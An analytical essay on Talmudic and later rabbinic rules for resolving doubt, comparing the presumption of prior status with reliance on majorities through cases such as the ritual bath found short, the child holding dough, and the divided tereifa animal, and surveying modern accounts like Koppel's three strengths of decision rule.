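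Thirteenth- and fourteenth-century authorities applied the case of the daughter to practical questions. Ran, one of the Spanish authorities who defended the presumption in the leprous house case, considered women who had immersed in a bath presumed to hold enough water. The next day it turned out to hold exactly 40 se'ah. A scholar wanted the women to immerse again because the water level often rose and fell. Ran disagreed, since nobody had found the bath short. But he inferred from the passage about the daughter that a bath known to run short at times has a less reliable status, and that anyone who used such a bath should immerse again.

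### The notched knife

When a slaughterer loses his knife before he can check it, the law presumes that it was still smooth. If he instead finds a notch in it after the slaughter, Rav Huna forbids the meat, even if the slaughterer spent the rest of the day breaking bones with the knife, because the hide of the animal's neck might have notched it before it reached the windpipe and gullet. Rav Chisda permits the meat. According to Hadran, he reasoned that bone certainly notches a knife, while hide only might.

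Rava objected with a case about immersion. A man comes out of the bath and later finds something stuck to him that would have kept the water from reaching his skin. He has handled the same kind of material all day since the immersion, so it probably got there afterward. The immersion still does not count unless he can say he is sure it was not there before. Rava thought this supported Rav Huna, because here too a likely later cause is not enough to make the earlier act valid.

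The rabbis defended Rav Chisda by saying that the man was impure to begin with and so keeps that status. But the animal was also forbidden while it was alive. They finally answered that the defect appeared on the man himself, while in the slaughterer's case it appeared in the knife, not the animal.

The Tosafists noticed that this distinction doesn't fit the bath. There, the shortage is in the bath, not the bather, yet he is still impure. They suggested that Rav Chisda's case differs because bone is so certain to notch a knife. Their alternative was that several doubts favor permitting the meat. The notch may have come from a bone. If it came from the hide, it may have formed only near the end of the cut, or the slaughterer may have cut with a different part of the blade.

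The Talmud permits the meat if the slaughterer broke bones with the knife after the slaughter, and forbids it if he did not. This ruling is easier to defend than a general rule for or against the earlier status. But in Rava's immersion case, the man's immersion was invalid even though he had an equally good explanation for what he found on his skin.

Rav Yosef once found a notch in the knife after slaughtering a series of animals and forbade as many as thirteen. This fits Rav Huna's view, since the first animal's hide might have notched the blade. On Rav Chisda's view, one could say that the first animal's neck bone notched it after a valid cut, so only the other twelve are forbidden. But the rabbis pointed out that if one blames a neck bone in order to be lenient, one could just as well blame the last animal's and permit them all.

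Later authorities looked for a general rule. Dafyomi.co.il's *When Do We Project a Pesul Retroactively?* cites Heller, who wrote *Shev Shema'tata*, as holding that a present defect is projected backward only when nobody knows when it arose, as with the bath or the notched knife. If a slaughterer becomes an idolater one afternoon, the meat from that morning is still permitted, because the date of his offense is known. Stricter authorities compared him to the leaking bath and suggested that he had been getting worse for some time. Heller separates the known act from the decline that may have led up to it, which works if the law disqualifies the man for the act, but less well if it disqualifies him for the character the act reveals.

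If a slaughterer turns out not to know the rules, the Shulchan Arukh permits his earlier meat if he once passed an examination, since he may have forgotten the rules only recently. If he never passed one, all of it is forbidden. Shabbatai HaKohen, a seventeenth-century commentator on the code, asked why the examined man is treated differently from the bath, which was also satisfactory once. One of his answers is that most people who slaughter are experts, while no such majority applies to the bath.

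### A starting point known only in hindsight

The man who never passed an examination has no known good status to preserve. The same difficulty arises when a butcher opens a cow and finds that it was a tereifa, after its owner has been making cheese from its milk for months. Milk from a tereifa is forbidden, so the owner needs to know when the defect arose.

The presumption of prior status would help him if the cow had once been known to be healthy. Nobody had looked inside it, but Yeshivat Har Etzion explains that a tereifa cannot live more than a year, so a cow that was alive until today must have been healthy more than a year ago. If that earlier health counts as a starting point, one can presume that the cow stayed healthy until after the last milking.

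The Tosafists rejected this. In their view, a presumption needs a status that people could establish at the time, and no one could have been certain at any point in the cow's life that it was healthy. They found support in the Talmud's argument for following the majority, where the rabbis cite the red heifer, which the law accepts despite a possible hidden defect because most animals are sound. They reasoned that if one could presume each animal healthy from its own past, the heifer would prove nothing about majorities.

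Their argument shows how the Talmud's rabbis treated such animals, but it doesn't fully explain why knowledge gained in hindsight shouldn't count. The owner now knows the cow was healthy a year ago as surely as the caretaker knows he once measured a full bath. The difference is that the caretaker could have relied on his measurement all along, while the owner learned that the cow had been healthy only after he had made the cheese.

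The medieval authority Asher ben Yechiel, known as the Rosh, looked for another way to permit the cheese. Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 81:3*, part of Karo's commentary on an earlier code, reports his reply that most animals are sound and that a majority is stronger than a presumption. Rashba and Ran also cited a lenient opinion in the name of Rabbi Shimshon. The later rule permits the cheese if the defect could have arisen just before the slaughter.

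That condition matters when the defect is visibly old. Rashba and Ran forbade cheese from an animal with a certain kind of sore, which puzzled Karo because the date of the sore was still in doubt. He suggests in Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 81:7* that such a sore cannot have formed at the time of slaughter. It would then have to have formed during the weeks when the owner was milking the cow, so he could no longer say that the cow was sound until slaughter.

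## What if most similar cases point the other way?

The Rosh relied on the rule that a majority is stronger than a presumption when he permitted the cheese. The Talmud's main test of this rule is a case about a small child and some dough, in which the majority and the presumption conflict.

### The child and the dough

Someone finds a child holding a piece of dough next to a batch of pure dough. The Sages rule that the batch is impure because children habitually poke at things, but Rabbi Meir rules that it is pure.

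Yeshivat Har Etzion's *80a* follows Rashi's explanation of the case. The piece of dough in the child's hand shows that he touched the batch, so the only question is whether he was impure. Most children poke about in rubbish heaps, where they are liable to touch dead creeping animals and become impure. But the dough was last known to be pure.

The Talmud reconstructs both sides' reasoning in Kiddushin 80a. Rabbi Meir points out that a minority of children do not poke about in rubbish. He combines this minority with the dough's prior status, and together they weaken the majority enough for the dough to stay pure. The Sages treat the minority as if it did not exist, so the majority prevails over the presumption of purity.

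Yeshivat Har Etzion's *אין בו דעת להישאל (ב)* (2021), a Hebrew lecture on this Mishnah, says the Tosafists recorded two opinions about why a majority prevails. One was that reason alone requires it. The other was that the red heifer proves it, because people rely on a majority to treat the heifer as sound, and its ashes then purify a man whose last known status is impure.

Rabbenu Tam, a leading twelfth-century Tosafist, read the case of the child differently. According to Dafyomi.co.il, he thought the child was certainly impure, because menstruating women hug and kiss small children. He took the question to be whether the child had touched the batch or someone else had handed him the piece. In the Tosefta, Rabbi Yose makes the ruling depend on whether the child could reach the dough, which would be pointless if everyone already knew he had touched it.

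Nahmanides also objected to Rashi's reading. He argued that the dough's earlier purity may be a reason to presume that nothing impure touched it, but has no bearing on whether a child has been playing in rubbish. Akiva Eiger, a later authority, asked why Rabbi Meir did not rely on the child's own earlier purity instead. *Nidah 16-22* (Newman, 2019) reports Rabbi Aryeh Leib Steinman's answer that if the child's earlier purity counted, it would count for every child, and no child would ever be ruled impure in a doubtful case, although most children are impure.

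### Why burn one batch and not another?

Suppose the dough is terumah. Resh Lakish, a third-century rabbi, reported that priests should burn it. His contemporary Yochanan said they should set it aside, neither eating nor burning it.

Resh Lakish's position follows easily from the Sages' reasoning, because if the minority does not exist, no doubt remains about the dough. Yochanan's position is harder to explain. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that he was allowing for the possibility that Rabbi Meir was right.

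Yet Yochanan would burn terumah in a similar case. A house contains dough, frogs and creeping animals, and someone finds bits of flesh in the dough. Dead frogs do not cause impurity. The dough is pure if most of the creatures in the house are frogs, but if most are creeping animals, it is impure and priests should burn it. Maimonides adopts both of Yochanan's rulings in *Mishneh Torah, Other Sources of Defilement 16* (Sefaria).

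Rashi attributed the difference to the kind of majority. The frogs and creeping animals are in the house, so someone could count them, as one can count ten shops. People know only from experience that most children poke about in rubbish, and Rashi thought such a majority was a weaker basis for burning terumah.

Koppel (2003), in *Resolving Uncertainty*, suggests that a majority known from experience might be weaker than a counted one because it requires more judgment. Someone has to decide which group the case belongs to and whether people have seen enough of that group. This child could be grouped with all children, children of his age, or children whose parents keep them away from rubbish. Counting usually requires much less judgment, but it still requires some, since creeping animals might lose limbs more often than frogs do.

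But Rashi's explanation has an odd result. Koppel says a countable majority decides a case, whether 51 percent or 99 percent. Yochanan would then burn the dough if 51 of 100 creatures in the house were creeping animals, but not if 95 of 100 children played in rubbish.

It also fits poorly with something else Yochanan said. In Hadran's *Niddah 18*, he lists three cases in which the Sages followed a majority and treated the result as certain. In one, the law treats a woman who miscarries a recognizable hand or foot as impure from childbirth, because most pregnancies produce a fully formed body. Nobody can count that majority either. The Tosafists add that in these three cases, too, the prior status was purity, yet priests burn the terumah.

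Rabbenu Tam thought the difference was the strength of the majority. He did not consider the majority of children a full one, so when set against the dough's prior status, it leaves only an even doubt. Doubtful impurity in a private place usually counts as impurity, but not when it depends on someone who cannot answer questions about what happened, such as a small child, so by Torah law the dough would be pure. The rabbis declared it impure because most people would think the majority was a full one, but they did not burn terumah on that basis.

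This explanation accounts for Yochanan's list better than Rashi's does, although Rabbenu Tam gives no figure for a full majority. It also explains Yochanan's caution. The priests lose the meal either way, but setting the dough aside, as Rabbi Shimon did with terumah in the case of the bath, avoids the risk of burning pure food.

The rabbis considered the details of a case as well as general habits. If chickens have pecked at dough in a house with impure water, Maimonides presumes that they drank first and wet the dough with their beaks. Here too the priests set terumah aside. But the dough is pure if the chickens had enough room to wipe their beaks on the ground between the water and the dough, or if the water was murky, because murky water would have left a visible mark. If the animal was a dog, the dough is pure even if the water was right beside it, since a dog does not leave food to drink.

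### Convicting a mother and son

Just before the dispute about terumah, the Talmud says that courts may execute people based on a presumption. Rabbah bar Rav Huna applied this to a man and woman who raise a boy and a girl in their house. If one of the adults commits incest with one of the children, the court may convict them as parent and child, even without proof of the relationship.

The Talmud then tells of a woman who came to Jerusalem with a small boy on her shoulders and raised him there. Later he had sexual relations with her, and a court had them both stoned. The Talmud explains that the court did this "not because he was definitely her son", but because he had been attached to her as a child is to his mother.

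It seems strange that a court would execute two people on the basis of a presumption when Yochanan would not burn a batch of dough on the basis of one. The stakes cannot explain the difference, since the court could have avoided an irreversible mistake by acquitting them.

However, the court had evidence of how this particular woman and boy had behaved for years, whereas the evidence about the dough concerned children in general. The dough also had an earlier status that contradicted that evidence, because people had known it was pure, while nobody had known the boy as another woman's son.

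Courts also need presumptions about parents. No witness can establish who fathered a child, so a court that required direct proof could never convict anyone of incest with a father. Koppel notes that the Talmud counts the presumption that a mother's husband is her child's father among the majorities courts cannot do without.

These are good reasons to treat the two as mother and son in everyday life but weaker reasons to execute them, because a woman who had adopted an orphan would have looked the same to the neighbors. The accused woman would have known whether the boy was hers, but the Talmud does not say what she told the court.

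Koppel compares this case with that of an abandoned baby whose mother must be one of a large group of women, all but one of them Jewish. For some purposes the law treats him as a Jew. But if he marries and his wife is unfaithful, a court cannot convict her of adultery, because Maimonides says that courts do not execute anyone on a doubt. If there were a thousand women in the group, the probability that the baby was Jewish would be 999 in 1,000. That might well be higher than the probability that the woman in Jerusalem was the boy's mother, so probability alone cannot explain who may be convicted.

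Here a majority known from experience is stronger than a countable one, the reverse of Rashi's explanation of the dough. Heller also thought that a majority known from experience could be stronger. In a passage quoted in the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Strategies for Navigating Uncertainty*, he says that the majority behind presumed fatherhood rests on reasoning and counts as certain. He says that people follow the majority of shops only because the Torah commands it, and that the doubt remains.

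Koppel concludes that neither kind is always stronger. He thinks the rabbis judged each generalization from experience separately and gave it one of three strengths, while a countable majority always has the same strength. This fits all the rulings, but it would fit almost any set of rulings unless each generalization's strength has an independent reason. The quality of the evidence about the woman and the boy could be such a reason.

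### Does the majority already include the prior status?

Rabbi Meir's argument seems to count the dough's earlier purity twice. Suppose, on Rabbenu Tam's reading, that someone had records of 100 cases in which an impure child was found holding dough beside a batch that had been pure. In 70 of these cases, the child had touched the batch. All 100 batches were pure beforehand, so the chance that a pure batch has become impure is already 70 percent, and this batch's earlier purity does not reduce it.

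Steinman answers Eiger with nearly the same point about the child. If all children start out pure but most become impure, the fact that a particular child started out pure is no evidence that he stayed that way.

An earlier observation does help when the majority comes from a broader group. Suppose that 60 of the 100 ritual baths in a district are short of water. Caretakers measured 40 of the 100 last month and found them full, and only 5 of those are short now. A measured bath therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of being short, rather than 6 in 10, because the measurement places it in a smaller group of more similar baths. The 1 in 8 figure already takes the measurement into account, so the measurement cannot be used to lower it again.

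The rabbis knew how to add frequencies. Rabinovitch (1969) cites a calculation in tractate Yevamot of the chance that a pregnant widow will bear a live son. Some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and half of live births are girls, so live sons are a minority. If a tenth of pregnancies miscarried, for example, 45 percent would produce a live son. The frequencies of miscarriages and girls can be added because they are separate outcomes of the same pregnancies. The dough's earlier purity is not such an outcome, so it cannot be added to the minority of children this way.

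Ri, one of the Tosafists, read Rabbi Meir in a way that avoids the problem. He held that the minority is enough by itself to create a doubt, and that a doubt involving a small child is resolved as pure. On his reading, the Talmud mentions the dough's prior status only to show that it does not support the majority. If it did, the minority would become a "minority of a minority", which even Rabbi Meir ignores.

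On this reading, Rabbi Meir can accept that the dough is probably impure. He denies only that an ordinary majority is enough to end the doubt. His rule works like a demanding standard of proof, and protects people from losing a status because of what usually happens to others. It also means they will sometimes eat food that is more likely impure than pure.

Rabbi Meir's treatment of a widow supports this reading. If a man dies childless, his brother must either marry the widow or release her in a ceremony before she may marry anyone else. If there is a child, the brother may not marry her. Suppose a man with two wives goes abroad with one of them, and the other hears that he has died. Most women conceive and give birth, so the wife abroad has probably had a child, and the wife at home would then be free to remarry. But the husband had no children when he left, and some pregnancies end in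 miscarriage.

In the translation on Sefaria, Rava explains that the minority and the prior status together exactly balance the majority. She may therefore marry neither the brother nor anyone else until she knows more. Yet the same two factors made the dough pure. The Tosafists explained that both cases are even doubts, but that such a doubt about a small child's impurity is resolved leniently.

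The rabbis made a similar distinction in tractate Chullin. They asked why Rabbi Meir should not combine a minority of cases with a prior status to permit something prohibited. They answered that he might declare a doubtful impurity pure but would not permit a doubtful prohibition. Yeshivat Har Etzion takes this to mean that the two factors together produce only a doubt, which other rules must then settle.

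It is less clear why Rabbi Meir thought minorities deserved so much attention. Stein Hain (2025), in *Din &amp; Daf*, collects cases in which Rabbi Meir seems to have feared a serious mistake. For instance, he did not let a minor marry his dead brother's widow, because the boy might turn out to be sterile, which would make the marriage a forbidden union with a brother's wife. But fear of a mistake does not explain the case of the dough, where taking the minority seriously makes the ruling more lenient.

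According to the Tosafists, the law does not follow Rabbi Meir. They point to the Talmud's question of how he could ever eat meat, since a minority of animals are tereifa. The Talmud's answer is that he followed the majority where nobody could check. Even jurists who accept the Sages' rule require people to check for defects that are rare but not very rare.

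## Does the presumption establish a fact or only direct action?

A majority can be evidence of what happened, but a prior status often is not. For example, the law may count a bather's earlier impurity against him even though that impurity has no bearing on the water in the bath. Jurists have therefore asked whether the presumption is a clarifying rule (in Hebrew, birur), which resolves a doubt by indicating what the facts are, or a rule of conduct (hanhaga), which directs action while the facts remain unknown.

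Yeshivat Har Etzion frames the question so that cases can test it. When a court relies on last month's measurement of a bath, it may be presuming that the water is still there and concluding that the bathers are pure. Or it may only be continuing its earlier ruling that whoever immerses there is pure, without presuming anything about the water. The bathers are pure either way, but the results can differ when one unknown fact matters to two legal questions and only one of them has a helpful prior status.

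### The unexamined slaughter

A slaughterer should examine the windpipe and gullet after the cut to confirm that he severed them properly. Suppose he forgets. If the cut was good, the meat is permitted and conveys no impurity. If the cut was bad, the animal is a carcass, which nobody may eat and which makes anyone who carries it impure.

Chullin 9a, in the translation on Sefaria, records two rulings about an animal when it is not known how it was slaughtered. Rabbi Elazar, son of Rabbi Yannai, forbade the meat but held that it does not convey impurity. According to a baraita, the meat is forbidden and also conveys impurity. The rabbis explained both rulings through Rav Huna's principle that an animal is presumed forbidden until someone knows how it was slaughtered. On the baraita's view, the animal is still presumed forbidden and is now dead, so it counts as a carcass. Rabbi Elazar presumed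 that the prohibition continued but did not presume impurity, because a living animal is forbidden as food but is not impure.

Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that the stricter view presumes the fact that the animal was never validly slaughtered, from which it follows that the meat is both forbidden and impure. Rabbi Elazar kept only the rulings that applied while the animal was alive, so he held that the meat was forbidden but not impure. His ruling can work only as an instruction about how to treat the meat, not as a description of the slaughter, since a valid cut would have made the meat permitted and an invalid one would have made it impure.

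The stricter ruling is weaker evidence for the factual reading. Its author may have thought that the presumption establishes facts, but he may also have thought that a court should not give one animal two rulings that cannot both be right.

### The mother and her daughter

The same problem arises with a child, who has no status from before her conception. In the Mishnah, translated in Hadran's *Ketubot 13*, people ask an unmarried pregnant woman who the father is, and she names a priest. Rabban Gamliel and Rabbi Eliezer believe her, but Rabbi Yehoshua does not. Until she brings proof, he presumes that the father's lineage disqualifies her from marrying a priest. The father might have been a mamzer (the child of an adulterous or incestuous union), for example.

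Two later rabbis disagreed about what Rabban Gamliel would say of a daughter born from the union. Yochanan thought that she too could marry a priest, while Elazar thought that only her mother could. Rabbah explained Elazar's view by saying that the mother was fit to marry a priest before she met the man and keeps that status, but the daughter never had it.

Elazar also cited a baraita in which everyone agrees that the daughter counts as a child whose father is unknown. Yochanan replied that such a child can still have sound lineage. For example, if one of ten priests fathers a son and nobody knows which, the son cannot serve as a priest, but his lineage is sound.

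Both women may marry priests if the man was fit, and neither may if he was not. A presumption that established his fitness would therefore help the daughter as much as her mother, while one that only continued the mother's status would leave the daughter's case undecided.

However, the case does not test the presumption alone, because the woman also says who the man was. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Ra'uha Medaberet* notes that if she knew nothing about him, even Rabban Gamliel would not permit her to marry a priest. The Rosh thought that, on Yochanan's view, her definite claim was enough to permit the daughter without any presumption. Elazar's reason may then have been unrelated to prior status. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Ha-makhshir Ba, Makhshir Be-vita* cites a later explanation that one witness can settle whether something is forbidden, as in the mother's case, but that two are needed for matters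 of personal status, such as the daughter's lineage.

It is also unclear what the mother's presumption is. Avraham points out that it might be the assumption that a decent woman would not have slept with a man forbidden to her. Such a presumption about conduct would be evidence about the man, so it would obviously help the daughter. Avraham reports that most commentators nevertheless treated the case as one of prior status.

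Rashi thought the daughter has no presumption of her own, but that a decision about the mother settles the daughter's case too. He applied this to Yannai, a Hasmonean king who was also high priest. There was a rumor that enemies had once captured Yannai's mother. Because the law assumes that captors rape a captive woman, her capture would have made him unfit for the priesthood. Two witnesses supported the rumor and two denied it. Medieval commentators asked why Yannai could not rely on his mother's earlier status. Rashi answered that she had never come before a court. If she had, the judges would have declared her fit, and their ruling would have covered her son too.

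On this view, the presumption is a step a court takes when it hears a case. Whether soldiers captured Yannai's mother cannot depend on whether she later went to court, so Rashi can hardly have thought that the presumption establishes what happened to her. But he did think that a court that has applied the presumption must accept what follows from it. In his commentary *Tosafot HaRosh*, the Rosh objects to requiring a hearing. If a fit mother cannot have an unfit son in such a case, it should not matter which of them comes to court.

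The Tosafists held that the child has a presumption of his own, inherited from the parent. Elchonon Wasserman, a twentieth-century scholar, explained that a man's status as a priest includes the status of his future sons, so disqualifying a son would change part of the father's status. The Tosafists attributed Elazar's strictness about the daughter to a special rabbinic standard for illicit unions. If they were right, we can learn little from his ruling about how the presumption normally works.

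### The divided animal

Avraham describes a seventeenth-century dispute that directly raised the question of contradictory rulings. A butcher slaughtered seven animals, one of which had a hole in its stomach that made it a tereifa. By the time anyone discovered the hole, he had cut up all seven animals, the pieces were mixed together, and he had sold one piece. The dispute was over what to do with another piece, still in the shop, that came from the same animal as the sold piece.

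The sold piece and the remaining piece came under different rules about majorities. The sold piece came under the rule for an item that has left its group before the doubt arises. The law assumes that such an item came from the majority, as with meat found in the street near ten shops, nine of which sell permitted meat. The remaining piece came under the rule for an item still in its place, for which the law ignores the majority. Koppel gives the usual example of a customer who bought meat in one of the ten shops and forgot which. His meat is forbidden, even though most of the shops sell permitted meat.

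David HaLevi Segal, known as the Taz, permitted the sold piece because it had left the majority. He permitted the remaining piece too, since one half of an animal cannot be a tereifa while the other half is sound. Others forbade the remaining piece because it was still in its place, and by the same premise they forbade the sold piece, even if nobody could trace it.

Hezekiah da Silva, who wrote *Pri Chadash*, rejected both views. He permitted the sold piece and forbade the other, adding that anyone who ruled differently knew nothing of these laws. Avraham explains that da Silva apparently saw the two rules as rules of conduct. A court that applies both does not contradict itself, because it makes no claim about whether the animal was sound or defective.

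Suppose each of the seven animals is equally likely to be the defective one, so that this animal has a six in seven chance of being sound. The Taz's ruling is then right about both pieces six times in seven and wrong about both otherwise. Forbidding both would be right only once in seven. Da Silva's ruling is always right about one piece and wrong about the other, so it cannot be meant to identify the defective animal. Neither can the rule that made the remaining piece forbidden, since that piece was as likely to be sound as the one sold.

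Heller, in *Shev Shema'tata*, first gave da Silva the best defense he could. He accepted that a decision about a ritual bath also decides the bather's case, because the man's purity results from the bath's validity. But neither piece of meat gets its status from the other. Both depend on whether the animal was the defective one, so da Silva could rule on each piece separately.

But Heller then argued that the case of the mother and daughter refutes this. The daughter's disqualification would not follow from her mother's. Both cases depend on who the man was, just as both pieces depend on which animal was defective. In practice, the law permits both women to marry priests, although only the mother has a prior status. Heller concluded that courts may not give contradictory answers even in cases of this kind, and that the whole animal is permitted.

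Shkop disagreed in his book *Sha'arei Yosher*. He thought the daughter is fit because she receives a presumption through her mother, as though she had existed as part of her mother before the union. Without that presumption, he said, the court would have permitted the mother and forbidden the daughter.

His proof comes from a later passage in tractate Ketubot about a priest's son whose mother may have been a divorcee. The father remains a priest either way, so a ruling about the son cannot contradict one about him. Yet the son benefits from the father's status, which is good evidence that a child can inherit a presumption. This removes the support that Heller drew from the daughter's case, though it does not prove that contradictory rulings are acceptable. Avraham adds that Heller contradicted his own view elsewhere in the same book.

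### Does anyone think it proves a fact?

Avraham thinks no commentator believed that the presumption proves a fact about the world. He therefore finds it misleading to say that Heller regarded it as a clarifying rule and Shkop regarded it as a rule of conduct. If Heller had believed that the presumption proves a fact, he could not have moved so freely between majority and prior status, since they would be different kinds of proof and each would need its own discussion.

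Avraham suggests two reasons why Heller might have demanded consistency anyway. One is that a court looks ridiculous if it permits half an animal and forbids the other half. The other is that a ruling should have some chance of being true, and a contradictory one has none. Either reason could apply even if the presumption proves nothing. Shkop did not accept every contradiction either, since he agreed that a decision about the bath removes the doubt about the bather. Avraham concludes that both men let the presumption settle something in law but disagreed about how far its effect extends.

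The case of a broken idol supports the claim that the presumption does not follow the probabilities. An idol may be used once its owner renounces it. Resh Lakish thought that someone who finds a broken idol may assume the owner has renounced it. Yochanan replied that it was certainly an idol and had only possibly been renounced, so it stays forbidden. According to Koppel, the Tosafists thought the owner had probably renounced it. If so, Yochanan's ruling preserves the idol's earlier status even though that status has probably changed.

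This seems to conflict with the rule that a majority is stronger than a presumption. Koppel cites the contemporary rabbi Osher Weiss, who answers that a majority requires a recognized class of cases with a known tendency, so a hunch about one event, however reasonable, does not qualify.

Prior status is sometimes evidence of present status, but the rule does not depend on this. A bath recently found full is less likely to be short of water than an unmeasured one, so Avraham goes too far when he writes that a bath's earlier state gives no indication of its present state.

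Shkop discussed a case in which someone sets down terumah before the Sabbath as an eruv, a deposit of food that extends how far he may walk that day, and the terumah is later found to be impure. If it became impure before nightfall, the eruv is invalid. Two witnesses say that it did, and two say that it became impure afterward. Shkop found two ideas in the presumption and thought one was closer to ordinary reasoning. The first is that a doubt cannot displace a certainty. The second is that when something has certainly changed, one should assume it changed as little, and so as late, as possible.

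A correspondent asked why Shkop considered only the second idea a rational judgment. Avraham, in *Sha’arei Yosher, Chapter 5*, replied that neither idea is a judgment of probability and that he saw no basic difference between them. He seems right about the date, because if a change was equally likely at any hour of the day, it is no more likely to have happened in the last hour than in the first.

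### Bodily and legal status

Many authorities hold that bodily status, meaning a physical condition, prevails when it conflicts with legal status. If the presumption were evidence, one would expect the weight of each to depend on the facts rather than on a ranking.

The ranking comes from a discussion of brides in Steinsaltz Center's *Ketubot Daf 75b*. A husband finds that his wife is not a virgin. She says someone raped her after the betrothal, in which case her husband owes her the full marriage payment. He says it happened before the betrothal. Rabbi Yehoshua does not accept her word, although her body was once intact and one could presume that it stayed so until the betrothal. Rava explained that Rabbi Yehoshua follows bodily status, but not against a man in possession of the money.

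Rava's evidence was a ruling about leprosy. A white patch on the skin makes a person impure if white hair then grows in it. If the hair was there before the patch, the person is pure. When nobody knew which came first, most of the rabbis declared the person impure, but Rabbi Yehoshua declared him pure.

The Tosafists thought Rabbi Yehoshua's reliance on the bodily status would be too obvious to mention if nothing opposed it. Rabbenu Tam therefore proposed that the man was already impure from an earlier affliction, perhaps a boil or a burn, when the new doubt arose. The earlier affliction then healed, leaving only the doubtful one. The man's legal status was impurity, while his bodily status was that of a man without the new affliction, and Rabbi Yehoshua followed the bodily status.

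Shkop explained the ranking by the order in which the questions arise. The doubt begins with whether the hair or the patch came first, and the man's purity depends on the answer. Once a presumption settles the first question, the other presumption has nothing left to settle. Avraham sees a difficulty, because Shkop also insisted that no presumption resolves a doubt about facts. Avraham answers that a presumption can settle a question in law while the facts remain uncertain. Because the physical question comes first, settling it in law also settles whether the man is pure.

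Avraham also suggests that a physical change is more substantial than a legal one and so needs a stronger reason. This is less convincing, because a bath that falls from 40 se'ah to 39 has hardly changed physically but can no longer purify anyone. Shkop's order of questions explains the ranking without relying on the size of the changes.

The case of the bath that ran short does not fit this ranking, because the bather's impurity did count against the bath's earlier fullness. The Tosafists raised this problem by comparing the bather with the bride. She too is known to have lost her earlier bodily status, and she was unmarried before the betrothal, so two factors seem to oppose her just as two opposed the bather. One Tosafist answered that her unmarried status does not count as a presumption when set against her bodily status. He did not explain why the bather's impurity should count for more.

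### From one prohibition to another

Rabbenu Tam's account assumes that impurity from one affliction can count when there is doubt about another. Authorities disagreed about whether a status carries over once its original cause has gone. Rashi and the Tosafists disagreed about this in the case of the animal that may have been badly slaughtered. Yeshivat Har Etzion adds the example of a man who was impure from a corpse and may since have touched a dead rodent.

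According to Har Etzion, the answer depends on whether the presumption continues facts or verdicts. Touching a corpse last week is no reason to suppose that a man touched a rodent today, so nothing carries over if the presumption continues facts. If it continues verdicts, "impure" can carry over even though the cause is new.

Avraham also treats the presumption as a legal rule rather than a factual one, yet his principle that a change needs a reason counts against carrying the status over, because the first cause has already ended. Calling the presumption a rule of conduct therefore does not settle whether a status carries over, which also depends on why the law prefers continuity. There is a case for carrying the status over if the purpose is to keep verdicts stable, but a much weaker one if the purpose is to avoid assuming changes without a reason.

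### When the law itself is in doubt

In some cases the facts are known and the law is uncertain, the reverse of the cases so far. Suppose authorities disagree about whether a certain leg injury makes an animal a tereifa, and a cow that walked normally yesterday suffers that injury today. One could argue that the cow was not a tereifa yesterday and so is not one now.

Many later authorities reject this argument. Judah Rosanes argued in *Mishneh LaMelekh*, his commentary on Maimonides' code, that the doubt is about what God taught Moses at Sinai, and that we cannot learn this from the earlier condition of a particular person or thing. Akiva Eiger took the same position.

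Avraham finds Rosanes's argument incomplete. A man's earlier purity does not show whether he later touched a corpse, but the presumption still applies. If the presumption can settle a question of fact without evidence, Rosanes needs another reason why it cannot settle a question of law.

One reason Avraham gives is that a ruling based on the presumption would not settle what the law is. If another cow were born with the same leg injury, it would have no earlier sound condition, so the ordinary rule of doubt would forbid it. The presumption would permit the first cow while the second remained forbidden, although the dispute about the injury is the same.

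Another reason draws on the Talmudic saying that the opposing views of the sages are both words of the living God. If both views are true, there is no single hidden answer, as there would be if a fact were missing.

The last reason is that a presumption must be in place before the doubt arises. A doubt about the law is, in a sense, as old as the law, so it existed before the cow was born. Continuing the earlier state of affairs would therefore mean continuing the doubt.

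The first two reasons assume that the presumption must settle the question, at least in law. Da Silva might not accept that, since he allowed one piece of an animal to be permitted and another piece of the same animal to be forbidden. Avraham thinks da Silva could accept the argument from timing.

Majority differs in that it can decide a question of law. A panel of judges rules by majority vote even when nobody disputes the facts. Koppel cites Wasserman's comparison between such a vote and the piece of meat found in the street. People would believe the prophet Elijah if he revealed that the meat came from the one forbidden shop, but they would ignore him if he sided with the minority of the judges. The vote makes the ruling, whereas the majority of shops, like prior status, stands in for a fact that someone might still discover.

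### Koppel's three strengths

Koppel, a computer scientist, replaces the choice between clarifying facts and directing conduct with three strengths of decision rule. The strongest (birur) dispels a doubt, so that the law proceeds as if the doubt had never existed. Courts treat a woman and the boy she raised as mother and son on this basis. The middle kind (hakhra'a) resolves the doubt but acknowledges that it existed. Following the majority of shops is an example. The weakest (hanhaga) is a default that breaks a tie when no stronger rule is available. Koppel's standard example of a default is prior status. *Probabilistic Foundations of Rabbinic Methods for Resolving Uncertainty* (Koppel 2017) keeps this classification.

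The scheme explains why a majority usually defeats prior status. It also explains Rabbi Meir's unusual position that most majorities drawn from experience have only the strength of a default, so they can neutralize a prior status but not overcome it. Koppel suggests that possession of money may be an exception, because he thinks the law treats it as a substantial reason in itself. That fits Rabbi Yehoshua, who followed bodily status except against a husband holding the money.

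Another example shows how a default breaks a tie. Before Passover, people search their houses for leavened food. Suppose a mouse then carries in a piece that is equally likely to be leavened or unleavened. The owner need not search again, because the possibility that the piece is unleavened agrees with the house's status as clean. But if the mouse took the piece from a pile that contained both kinds, in circumstances where the law ignores majorities, he must search. Koppel explains that the piece then has the mixed status of the pile and is no longer treated as a case of two possibilities, so there is no tie for the default to break.

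Some uses of the presumption do not look like a last resort. In the dispute about the red heifer, the early rabbis used it to prevent a doubt from arising, which is what Koppel's strongest rules do. If presumptions about bodily status regularly override those about legal status, some presumptions must also outrank others. Koppel's scheme ranks the presumption well against majorities, but it needs more detail to cover conflicts between presumptions.

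### Rulings that persist

Gabbay and Koppel (2011), in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning*, argue that the rules for doubt direct action and are not estimates of probability. In their simplest model, the law requires action x₁ if condition a₁ is true and action x₂ if condition a₂ is true. If neither action is required, y follows. When each condition is an even doubt, the court formally decides against x₁ and, separately, against x₂, and so arrives at y, even if it knows that at least one of the conditions must be true.

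They also argue that a ruling, once made, persists. In their notation, HR(s) is the set of rulings available in situation s. When an action leads to a new situation s′, people keep the existing rulings, and may add others, without reassessing what is likely in the new situation. HR(s) is therefore a subset of HR(s′).

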